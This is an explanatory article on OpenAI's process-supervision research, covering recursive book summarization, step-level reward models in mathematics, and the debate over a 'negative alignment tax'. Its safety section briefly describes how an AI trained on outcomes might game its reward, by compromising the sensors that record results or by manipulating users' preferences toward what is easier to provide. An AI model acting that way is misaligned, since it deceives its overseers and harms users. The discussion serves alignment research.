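# OpenAI's process supervision research and what it shows about long multi-step reasoning

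## How did OpenAI supervise a task too long for people to check?

Process supervision trains an AI model with feedback on each step of its work, such as each line of a mathematical solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. OpenAI compared the two in a 2023 mathematics experiment, but its work on supervising a long task piece by piece began earlier, with a model that summarised whole novels.

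Training needs a signal that separates better output from worse. A video game's score can serve as that signal, but most writing has no score, so developers rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns to produce outputs that earn a higher reward, and in RL from human feedback, that reward comes from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its scores then stand in for their judgements during training, which uses far more outputs than anyone could pay people to read.

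All of this assumes that people can tell which output is better. With long or specialised work they often cannot, or checking is too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, give the example of summarizing an entire scientific sub-field. A developer could train the model on something easy to measure, such as how often the summary's words relate to the topic, but would then get a model that is good at that measure and not necessarily at summarizing. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily evaluate.

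Long tasks produce intermediate work as well as a final answer. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer (their chain of thought), and a developer can reward either the answer or the steps that led to it. Checking a numerical answer takes almost no effort, but nobody can properly check a summary of a novel without reading the novel.

### The tree of summaries

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. In the general form of this method, the model itself would learn how to split the task. For example, a research report on climate policy might lead to a question about the most promising interventions, then to one about food waste, and so on until the questions are small enough for a person to judge. For books, the researchers used a simpler version in which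 a fixed program divided the text and the model learned only to summarise. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI's post announcing the work, presented it as a test of alignment techniques, with the aim that people's ability to evaluate models should grow with the models' abilities.

A program divides the book into passages, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it can, and the model summarises each passage. The program then joins several summaries together for the model to summarise, and this repeats until a single summary is left. The same model is used at every level because its input always consists of text to condense and some context. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also gets as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit. The researchers also tried supplying the raw text that came before, but the results were worse.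 Their models, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so they had no room to make use of it.

An average book came to about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each, or roughly 120,000 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group in at most 192 tokens, which left about 20 summaries. Two more levels usually followed. The model would summarize the 20 in groups of up to eight, leaving about three, and then use those three to write the summary of the book in at most 384 tokens. A few books needed another level.

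Human labels entered in two forms. Labellers first wrote summaries themselves, and the model learned to imitate these demonstrations. Then the model produced two summaries of the same input and a labeller picked the better one. From such comparisons the reward model learned to assign a number r(x, y) to a summary y of an input x, so that the difference between two summaries' numbers estimates the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. In the last stage RL trained the summarising model to maximise

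r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the imitation-trained model from which it started, and β was 0.02 in most runs. The second term penalises drift away from π₀. Drift was a real nuisance here. When the researchers started a new round of RL from the previous RL model, they found at one point that it strongly favoured summaries opening with "[X] reflects", and so they went back to the latest imitation-trained model each time.

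Training also moved up the tree from the bottom. Above the passages, the model summarises its own summaries, so labellers would waste their time judging higher-level summaries if the lower ones were nonsense. Wu and colleagues therefore started with the opening passages of books, then added the "first subtree" (those passages and the one summary directly above them), and sampled from the full tree only once the lower levels looked reasonable.

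### What the labellers saw, and what they did not

Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write a summary of it. One piece of the tree took them 10 to 15 minutes, whether they wrote one summary or made a set of three comparisons. Each label was therefore more than fifty times faster to collect than a summary of a whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent collecting about 100,000 labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

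However, decomposition saves people time only because the model fills in most of the tree and people label a sample. A tree of the size described above has some 220 nodes, each of which is one summarising task. Labelling them all would take a person roughly 37 to 56 hours for a single book, several times as long as reading it. The method therefore relies on the model and its reward model applying what they learned from the sampled pieces to all the others.

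Collecting comparisons was a better use of labellers' time than collecting more demonstrations. In a test on opening passages with a 6-billion-parameter model, RL using 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat imitation of 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison also took about a third as long as a demonstration.

One of the two most important design decisions about the labels was to have labellers judge each summary only against its direct input, which is the book's text at the bottom of the tree and a handful of summaries higher up. If a passage summary blames the wrong brother for a murder, a summary one level up that repeats the mistake looks accurate to its labeller, and one that corrected it would look wrong. This holds even at the top, where the labeller who judged a summary of the whole book during training saw only a few summaries and not the book. Wu and colleagues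 knew this and would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the stretch of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original on doubtful points. They note that the reward at the top would then have been the "true" one. They did not do this because context windows were short, and because it would have taken more engineering and made the labellers' job harder.

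The other decision was to treat each node as its own RL episode, the stretch of behaviour over which rewards count together. No reward passed from one node to another, so when the model summarized a passage, it was not rewarded for keeping a detail that the ending depends on or penalized for dropping it.

Together, the two decisions make this an unusually pure case of process supervision. People rewarded every kind of step, and no reward during training depended on whether the final summary was faithful to the book. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can also trace it down the tree to the passage it came from.

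### The test on forty books

For the evaluation, the researchers did pay people to read whole books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and assigned two labellers to each. Each labeller read the book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and the other labeller's from 1 to 7. These ratings measured the quality of whole-book summaries, which training had never rewarded directly.

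The best model had 175 billion parameters. Over 5% of its summaries scored 6, which OpenAI says is about the average score for human summaries, and over 15% scored 5. The model's average score was well below the human average. RL did significantly better than imitation alone at this size, and by a smaller margin at 6 billion parameters.

Typical summaries read like lists of events. Labellers complained most that the model mixed up characters' actions and that summaries missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Non-fiction did better, with all six non-fiction books in the set among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

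Whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the final summary inherits errors from every level beneath it. But the result matters for step-level supervision in general, because high ratings on the individual tasks were a poor guide to the rating of the final summary.

A second result is that a model trained on the first subtree alone did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. This is encouraging for supervising long work cheaply, because people had labelled only the opening stretch of each book and one level above it. But it also means that the labels from higher up seem to have helped very little. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite its extra data. The researchers suspected several causes. They had hardly tuned the largest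 models. Labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which makes labels from high in the tree noisier. And RL drew only about a third of its tasks from the passages, which make up most of any real tree. But the researchers say that most of these reasons do not explain why more data should make a model worse, and they could not rule out a bug or chance.

Wu and colleagues also described the method's limits. Errors compound as summaries are combined, and important details can be left out from the start. Small signs of growing love or resentment may together be what a novel is about, yet each may be too slight to include in the summary of any one passage. A detail in a mystery may matter only in light of the last chapter. A passage can also mislead when read out of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes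 clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only that passage might well have accepted the mistake. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split up the task might ease some of these problems, though probably not the loss of diffuse themes, and they left open which kinds of task can be decomposed at all.

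### Hierarchical merging after 2021

Later researchers mostly kept the tree structure but did not train models for the task. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, prompted existing models to summarise chunks of a book and merge the results, a method now called hierarchical merging. They compared it with incremental updating, in which a model works through the book in order and keeps revising one running summary. In GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, annotators marked 353 coherence errors after merging and 840 after updating. However, they preferred the updated summaries for detail in 83% of pairs, so their overall preference for merging was narrow, at 54% to 44%. The annotators saw only the summaries, so their error counts measure coherence, not accuracy. Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *BookAsSumQA*, had models answer questions about 30 books using only summaries.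 Merging again scored slightly higher, though its scores fell as the books got longer.

Faithfulness is harder to test, because the person checking has to know the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read one of 26 new novels for pleasure. These readers checked 3,158 claims from merged summaries and judged between 69% and 91% of them faithful, depending on the model. They also reported important omissions in 52% to 85% of the summaries. It is unclear how much merging contributed to these problems. Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model, had little to merge because it worked with chunks of 180,000 tokens, longer than most of the books. But GPT-4 with chunks of 2,048 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo with chunks of 100,000 both scored about 78% for faithfulness, which suggests that reducing the number of merges alone does not make a summary more accurate.

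The same study shows that checking the final result is still slow. Each reader needed about 11 hours to check five summaries of a book they already knew. Models could not replace these readers, since even the best automatic checker, with the entire book in its prompt, scored only 0.58 out of 1 on F1 when looking for unfaithful claims. F1 counts both missed errors and false alarms. Those models date from early 2024, but the difficulty lies partly in the task. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for errors in summaries of novels, also requires verification across distant chapters, where local fact-checking is not enough.

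Merging does seem to add errors of its own. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) observe that repeated merging can amplify details a model has invented, so they give the model relevant passages from the source as it merges. This raised Llama 3.1 models' scores on automatic measures of faithfulness and quality for court documents and recent novels. OpenAI's researchers had wanted a similar remedy for their labellers in 2021 but put it off, though in Ou and Lapata's version the model consults the original and no human judge is involved.

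A more general account of when splitting pays comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*. They write the share of the ideal score that a split system retains as a product of three factors:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

The task factor is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every chunk were handled perfectly and merged in the best possible way. The aggregator factor measures how far the actual merging falls short of that best merge, and the model factor measures the damage from mistakes on individual chunks. If each were 0.9, the three multiplied together would leave about 73% of the ideal score. The limits OpenAI's researchers described fit this scheme fairly well. A theme spread too thinly to appear in any passage summary lowers the task factor, and feedback on individual steps cannot raise it. Such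 feedback can improve the model factor, which falls when a passage summary is muddled.

Xu and colleagues argue that, beyond some length, the errors a model makes by reading a whole text at once must outweigh the losses from splitting it, provided those errors grow faster than in proportion to the text's length. In their experiments with 2024 models on inputs of 128,000 tokens, splitting beat a single pass on summarisation but failed on a task in which the model had to name a masked character from dialogue scattered over a whole script. They scored summaries by word overlap with a reference, which is a weak test of whether a summary is true.

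Models no longer need books split up to summarise them. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, whose context windows hold a million tokens, the full text of 25 classics in a single prompt. They then compared the summaries with ones the same models wrote from memory. The two models judged the full-text summary more complete for most books. For a few, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they often judged the summary from memory more complete. In those cases the models plainly made poor use of the book they were given, and the researchers suspect that they lose track of the middle of a very long text. The study did not test merging summaries of sections, so it leaves open whether the 2021 tree is still useful for books.

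Researchers have since returned to recursion as a way of using models. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input outside the model's context and let the model write code that inspects it, splits it and calls a model on the parts. OpenAI's researchers had named letting the model choose the split as an open question. On a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58 with one level of these calls. The paper did not test book summaries, and people label none of the parts. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) uses only two operations, one that opens a fresh context for a subtask and one that returns the answer and discards the reasoning behind it. This keeps every context short, but the level above has only the answers to work from, much as OpenAI's labellers did,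 and no record of how the level below reached them.

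## Did labelling every step beat checking the final answer?

The book project trained its model only with feedback on the pieces of a task, so it could not show whether this works better than feedback on the finished result. Mathematics makes the comparison possible because people can check a solution line by line and a program can check its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained reward models both ways and found that the one trained on step labels was better at picking out correct solutions.

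### A fixed generator and two kinds of reward model

The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems with known answers. The best earlier score on it was 50.3%, according to Lightman's (2023) talk on the work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*.

The generator, the model that writes the solutions, was a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text. The researchers trained it further on mathematical material, and then on solutions that had reached the right answer, so that it would write one step per line. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, and the reward models only chose among solutions the generator had already written. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the result, describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the generator never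 learned from such rewards.

In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The better reward model's top choice is right more often. Lightman and colleagues also compared both reward models with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model.

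An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on whole solutions, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. A program could label solutions for the ORM by comparing each final answer with the key, but people had to label the steps for the PRM. OpenAI published the step labels it collected as a dataset called PRM800K.

### What the labellers did

Labellers marked every step of each solution positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards the solution. A neutral step meets the same standard but makes no progress, though in practice labellers also used this label for valid steps that were unhelpful or subtly misleading. All other steps are negative.

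In one example, the problem was to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller marked the first two lines of the generator's solution neutral because they only restate the task and propose factorising both numbers. The third line factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked that line negative and stopped there, after about four and a half minutes on the solution.

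Labelling steps only up to the first error kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one.

The team looked for solutions with errors that were not obvious, because people learn little from marking obvious ones. For most of the project, it worked in ten rounds. In each round it ranked new solutions with its best PRM so far, gave labellers the highest-ranked ones that had reached a wrong answer, and then retrained the PRM. Since the PRM had ranked these solutions highly despite their wrong answers, it had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

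Lightman said in his talk that many of the labellers were doctoral students in mathematics or physics. Before the main phase, each had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team gave labellers further test questions during the work and dropped those whose quality slipped too far.

Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, but no worked solution. Known answers helped the researchers select solutions with a hidden mistake, and labellers could then tell from the answer that a mistake was there. A team labelling steps for problems with no known answer would have neither form of help.

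The full dataset holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or about eleven per solution. After removing quality-control items and labels from unfinished tasks, the researchers used about 800,000 labels for training, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The average is only a rough guide to solution length, because labelling stopped at the first error and labellers sometimes rated several alternatives for the same step. But the "multi-step reasoning" studied here was only about a page of school mathematics per solution. The solutions printed in the paper are mostly ten to twenty-odd short lines, and the researchers discarded test solutions that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens.

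### Turning step scores into a solution score

The ORM predicts whether a solution is correct, and its prediction at the last token serves as the score. The PRM makes a prediction after every step, so the researchers needed a rule for combining these into one number. They used the probability that every step is correct, computed as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p_t is the probability that the PRM assigns to step t being correct, and T is the number of steps. Three steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 give the solution a score of 0.94. If the last step is at 0.40 instead, the score drops to 0.39, so a single doubtful step is enough to make the whole solution score low.

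The rule also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.82, and a hundred give 0.37, which is lower than the score of the three-step solution whose last step is probably wrong. Some of this penalty is fair, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong, but the rule also multiplies small doubts about sound steps. Lightman and colleagues call the bias slight, and it made little difference on solutions as short as theirs. The PRM solved 78.2% of the test problems with this rule and 77.6% when they scored each solution by its lowest step, which would give the hundred-step solution 0.99.

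*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed bound. In the paper's experiments, PRMs fell behind ORMs as solutions got longer. These PRMs already rated each solution by its lowest step score, so using that instead of the product of step scores does not solve the problem.

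### The main result

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the researchers had kept out of training. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM was right on 29 more problems than the ORM. It was ahead at every number of solutions per problem tested, and its lead widened as that number grew.

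That widening matters because a larger sample contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that score well. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as N increased, while the PRM's did not. Large samples helped most on the hardest problems. In one trigonometry problem, which the researchers picked as a showcase, the generator was right in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about two in 1,860. The PRM ranked a correct solution first, whereas majority voting would almost certainly fail on a problem like that.

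The researchers also tried questions from recent American AP exams, which are for advanced high-school courses, and from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. This time they chose among 100 solutions.

| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (held out) | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
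| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All recent exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the PRM's nine-point lead over it reflects a weak ORM. On the AMC, where the ORM did much better than majority voting, the PRM was ahead of it by only three or four questions. The paper's text lists 224 exam questions, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234.

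These exams also helped check for contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training, because their questions were newer than GPT-4's pretraining data. People discuss MATH problems online, and the researchers could not guarantee that they had removed every copy or paraphrase. They expected any contamination to help all three methods about equally.

Contamination has since become a bigger worry for the 500 problems, which researchers still use under the name MATH-500. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that such tests can mislead, because with 80% of the text given, the same kind of test flags 6.2% of problems from a 2026 competition that no model under test could have seen. After correcting for this, the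 paper still found a signal specific to Qwen2.5. Absolute scores on MATH-500 are therefore less trustworthy than comparisons between reward models that choose from the same solutions.

### Separating the label from the data

The two reward models in the large-scale comparison learned from different solutions, so the experiment did not compare the labelling methods directly. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a separate set roughly ten times as large. PRM800K alone would have given the ORM very few correct solutions to learn from, and training it on PRM800K mixed with random solutions did not improve its performance. The team therefore compared the best model it could build with each kind of label. OpenAI ran the experiment only once at this scale because it was expensive.

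False positives also complicated the comparison. A program that checks only the final answer approves solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and these train the ORM to accept such reasoning. A more careful judge of whole solutions would avoid these false positives, so it is debatable whether they count against outcome supervision in general.

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three series of reward models on identical sets of solutions. The first series learned from the large PRM's labels for each step up to the first error. The second learned from a single label for each solution, which was "correct" if the large PRM accepted every step. The third learned from labels produced by a program that checked the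 final answer, as before.

Reward models trained on the large PRM's overall verdict did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks, so false positives explain part of the gap. Models trained on its step verdicts did better still, with any number of solutions per problem from 1 to 200. Both kinds of verdict came from the same judge and covered the same solutions, but the step verdicts also gave the location of the error. Their advantage is the paper's best evidence that the location itself is valuable.

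This comparison uses the same number of solutions for both methods, but the work needed to label them can differ. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labelling the steps takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. With an answer key, outcome labels take no human work, so a developer can collect far more of them. Lightman said in his talk that the rest of the gap "maybe could be closed with a lot more data". The large ORM had about ten times as many solutions and still did worse, though its labels included false positives.

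The large PRM also misjudged some solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, but then counted only five ways to swap a matching pair, one for each colour, which gave 1/6. Once Alice's ball is in Bob's bag, two of his six balls have that colour, and he can return either one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the faulty line, which looks reasonable unless the reader redoes the count, whereas a human labeller would at least have known that 1/6 was wrong.

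### Why the location of an error helps

Lightman and colleagues explain their result by credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a piece of work caused its success or failure. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) is trained on labels that mark a whole solution right or wrong, so it has to infer where a wrong solution failed. Most solutions to hard problems are wrong, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. If 95% of attempts fail, that label provides about 0.07 bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of eleven steps, a label showing its location provides about 3.5 bits.

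The same explanation fits an earlier, seemingly conflicting result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found similar final-answer accuracy with both kinds of supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study having far fewer step labels than theirs.

Theorists disagree about how fundamental the advantage is. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider RL from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. Their method fits step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. If the same step occurs in many attempts, good and bad, its value can be estimated from their totals. They prove that learning this way is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data covers the steps a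 good policy would take. They argue that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

However, polynomial factors can be large. Their bound on the error is proportional to H^(3/2)/√n, where H is the number of steps and n the number of attempts. If attempts were ten times as long, keeping the bound constant would take a thousand times as many attempts, though this is an upper bound and the true requirement may be far lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives a smaller factor, with outcome labels requiring about H/ln H times as many examples as step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. Both results leave open that more outcome data could close the gap, and that step labels could greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

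### Getting more from each label

OpenAI also used the small models to test whether it had been right to select convincing mistakes. This is a form of active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. The researchers trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, then had it score 1,000 more for each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of those left over. They estimated that labelling one solution chosen this way helped as much as labelling about 2.6 random ones. In his talk, Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

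Retraining the selecting model between rounds should have helped further by keeping its selection of convincing mistakes up to date. But training became unstable for reasons the researchers could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. The researchers had used repeated retraining to collect PRM800K, but testing that choice at full scale would have cost too much. The 2.6-fold figure therefore applies to a simpler procedure than the one that produced the dataset.

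Later work needed far fewer human labels. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a PRM that writes out its reasoning before it judges each step. They had a reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its checks whose verdicts matched the human labels. This used about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the dataset. On ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first error in a mathematical solution or report that there is none, the new PRM scored up to 8 points higher than a conventional PRM trained on the whole dataset. The new PRM started from a model that could already reason at length, which may be why so few labels were enough.

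### Does the result hold up?

Finding errors well does not guarantee a better choice among solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions by a Qwen model. It averaged 64.9% over seven benchmarks, slightly below majority voting at 66.2%. But on ProcessBench, which tests error-finding, it scored 56.5 out of 100, ten points more than the best of three comparison PRMs they trained on larger, unfiltered sets of automatic labels. The PRM had only eight solutions to choose from, and they came from a different model than the one whose mistakes OpenAI's labellers had marked.

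Zhang and colleagues also blame the evaluation method. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer that rests on flawed steps, so a PRM can lose points for correctly rejecting such a solution. Lee and colleagues, however, treat solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer as recoveries that a PRM ought to accept. They found that such solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench cases and that PRMs did especially badly on them. Whether a PRM should accept one depends on whether the model corrected its mistake or was lucky, and checking the final answer cannot distinguish the two. A PRM cannot learn the difference from OpenAI's labels either, because they stop at the first error.

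Lee and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's central comparison under more even conditions, training both kinds of reward model on PRM800K from the same base model. The PRM again beat the ORM at choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the two were about equal. But a language model had supplied the step labels for that broader test, and their own experiments showed that conventional PRMs are highly sensitive to errors in such labels. The tie could reflect poor labels, longer solutions or a real limit of step-level feedback outside mathematics.

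## Did OpenAI show a negative alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI write that any such tax may keep developers from using alignment methods, because they are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. They conclude from their mathematics result that process supervision has a negative tax, because it is safer than outcome supervision and also performs better.

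OpenAI's researchers argue that feedback on steps is safer than feedback on outcomes because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, rather than any reasoning that reaches the right answer. People can follow such reasoning, and the model has less chance to exploit a flawed measure of success. The researchers also argue that process supervision leads to more correct answers, so developers have no reason to avoid it, and even those who care little about safety may adopt it. The mathematics experiment supplied evidence for the gain in correct answers, while the claim about safety came from earlier work.

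### Where the safety argument comes from

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" and cite *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. Ought contrasts systems that developers optimise for a final result with systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same reason.

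The essay makes two arguments. First, outcome data is hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting over decades or setting policy. If people can break these tasks into short steps, they can train a model on the steps without waiting for the outcome. Second, a capable enough system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing the job, for instance by compromising the sensors that record the outcome. Ought called process supervision "safety by construction" because people would know what each component does and why it is there. Readable steps aren't enough for that, so Ought also wanted to limit the computation hidden inside each component. In OpenAI's experiment, however, a large language model wrote each line of a solution, and the labellers never saw the model's internal workings.

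Ought expected safety to involve some loss of performance. It acknowledged that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that research on vision and language had moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. OpenAI's result does not refute this, because the experiment did not train a generator end to end on outcomes.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave a more precise version of the safety argument, about tampering. Suppose an assistant deals with the same user many times, and training rewards it for the user's total satisfaction. The assistant could earn more by shifting the user's preferences towards things that are easier to provide. In ordinary RL, the signal for an action at step i includes every later reward:

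r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

Here T is the last step. If a nudge at step 3 leads to higher ratings at step 20, training strengthens the nudge. Suppose instead that people judge each action separately and only r_i counts towards the action at step i. The nudge may still happen and may still change the user, but the higher ratings at step 20 no longer strengthen it. Unlike a penalty for manipulation, this works even if nobody notices the manipulation.

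The argument holds only if the judgement of an action does not depend on what the action later brought about, and later rewards are not credited to it. OpenAI's book project, which treated each summary as a separate episode, came close to meeting both conditions. The mathematics experiment used no RL, so it could not test the argument.

### What the experiment measured

The PRM's 78.2% is the share of problems on which its chosen solution had the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues did not report how often those solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, or whether people found them easier to follow than the ORM's choices. The result nearest to a safety finding is that a larger search slightly lowered the ORM's accuracy on the easiest problems but not the PRM's. Searching harder for a high score is a mild way of exploiting a reward model, though the only harm from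 failure in this test was a wrong answer to a school problem.

An early objection on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, was that the results are about capability and relate to safety only by analogy. OpenAI's own description of the work partly supports this objection. In his talk for the OpenAI Forum, Lightman said his team was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that favours looking for methods that improve both safety and capability, warns against "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as safety work when they don't improve alignment. A method with a negative alignment tax must improve both alignment and performance, and OpenAI tested only performance.

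OpenAI also went beyond its experiment when it announced that process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason in ways that people endorse. In the experiment, only the reward model learned from the human labels. Choosing solutions with a PRM probably gives users reasoning that people would be more likely to accept, but it doesn't change the generator, and the safety argument is about what a model learns to do when it is rewarded in training.

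It is unclear how independent the step labels were of outcomes, since known answers guided both the choice of solutions and the labellers who judged them. Because of this selection, only 13% of the solutions labelled in the main phase ended correctly, compared with about 85% in a small opening phase. The researchers showed labellers the answers to help them resolve their own misunderstandings.

Relying on known answers does not allow tampering, since a generator cannot change the answer to a problem in a dataset. It matters more for Ought's hope of supervising tasks whose outcomes nobody knows, because we cannot tell from PRM800K how good step labels would be without known answers. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators even more help by providing a full reference solution.

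OpenAI's measurement of the alignment tax also leaves out the cost of human labels, because the experiment did not compare the methods at equal cost. Where an answer key exists, a developer with a fixed budget could use outcome supervision instead and spend the savings on a larger model or more outcome data.

OpenAI qualified the claim in its announcement with "at least in the math domain", and said both there and in the paper that it is unknown how broadly the results will generalise. The experiment showed that a PRM chose correct answers more often than an ORM. It did not show that the PRM made anything safer, so "negative alignment tax" was still a hypothesis.

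### What happened when researchers trained the generator

Uesato and colleagues had already measured something closer to the safety claim, with generators that did learn from feedback. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they reported the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained at least one mistake. For the second measure, human raters checked 200 solutions with correct answers per model. One model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

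They started from a 70-billion-parameter model and either showed it five worked problems or trained it to imitate human-written solutions. They then ran RL in rounds. In each round, the model generated 96 attempts at each problem and learned to imitate the ones they kept. Depending on the setup, they kept attempts with a correct final answer or the attempt an ORM scored highest. With a PRM, they instead chose among 96 candidates for the next line at every step. At test time, they again used a reward model to help choose among 96 solutions.

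| Generator started from | RL kept solutions by | Reward model at test time | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM score | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | No RL | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM score | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
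| Human-written solutions | PRM score | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise that 12.4% of correct answers had flawed reasoning in what they give as the best result for RL on final answers, compared with 3.8% with a PRM. But those two generators had different starting points. When RL on final answers followed training on human-written solutions, the rate was only 3.7%, about the same as with either reward model. The raters also often disagreed. The 3.7% would be 0.5% if only mistakes that both raters found counted, and 6.9% if either rater's verdict were enough. Differences of a few tenths of a point are meaningless here, as each amounts to less than one solution in 200.

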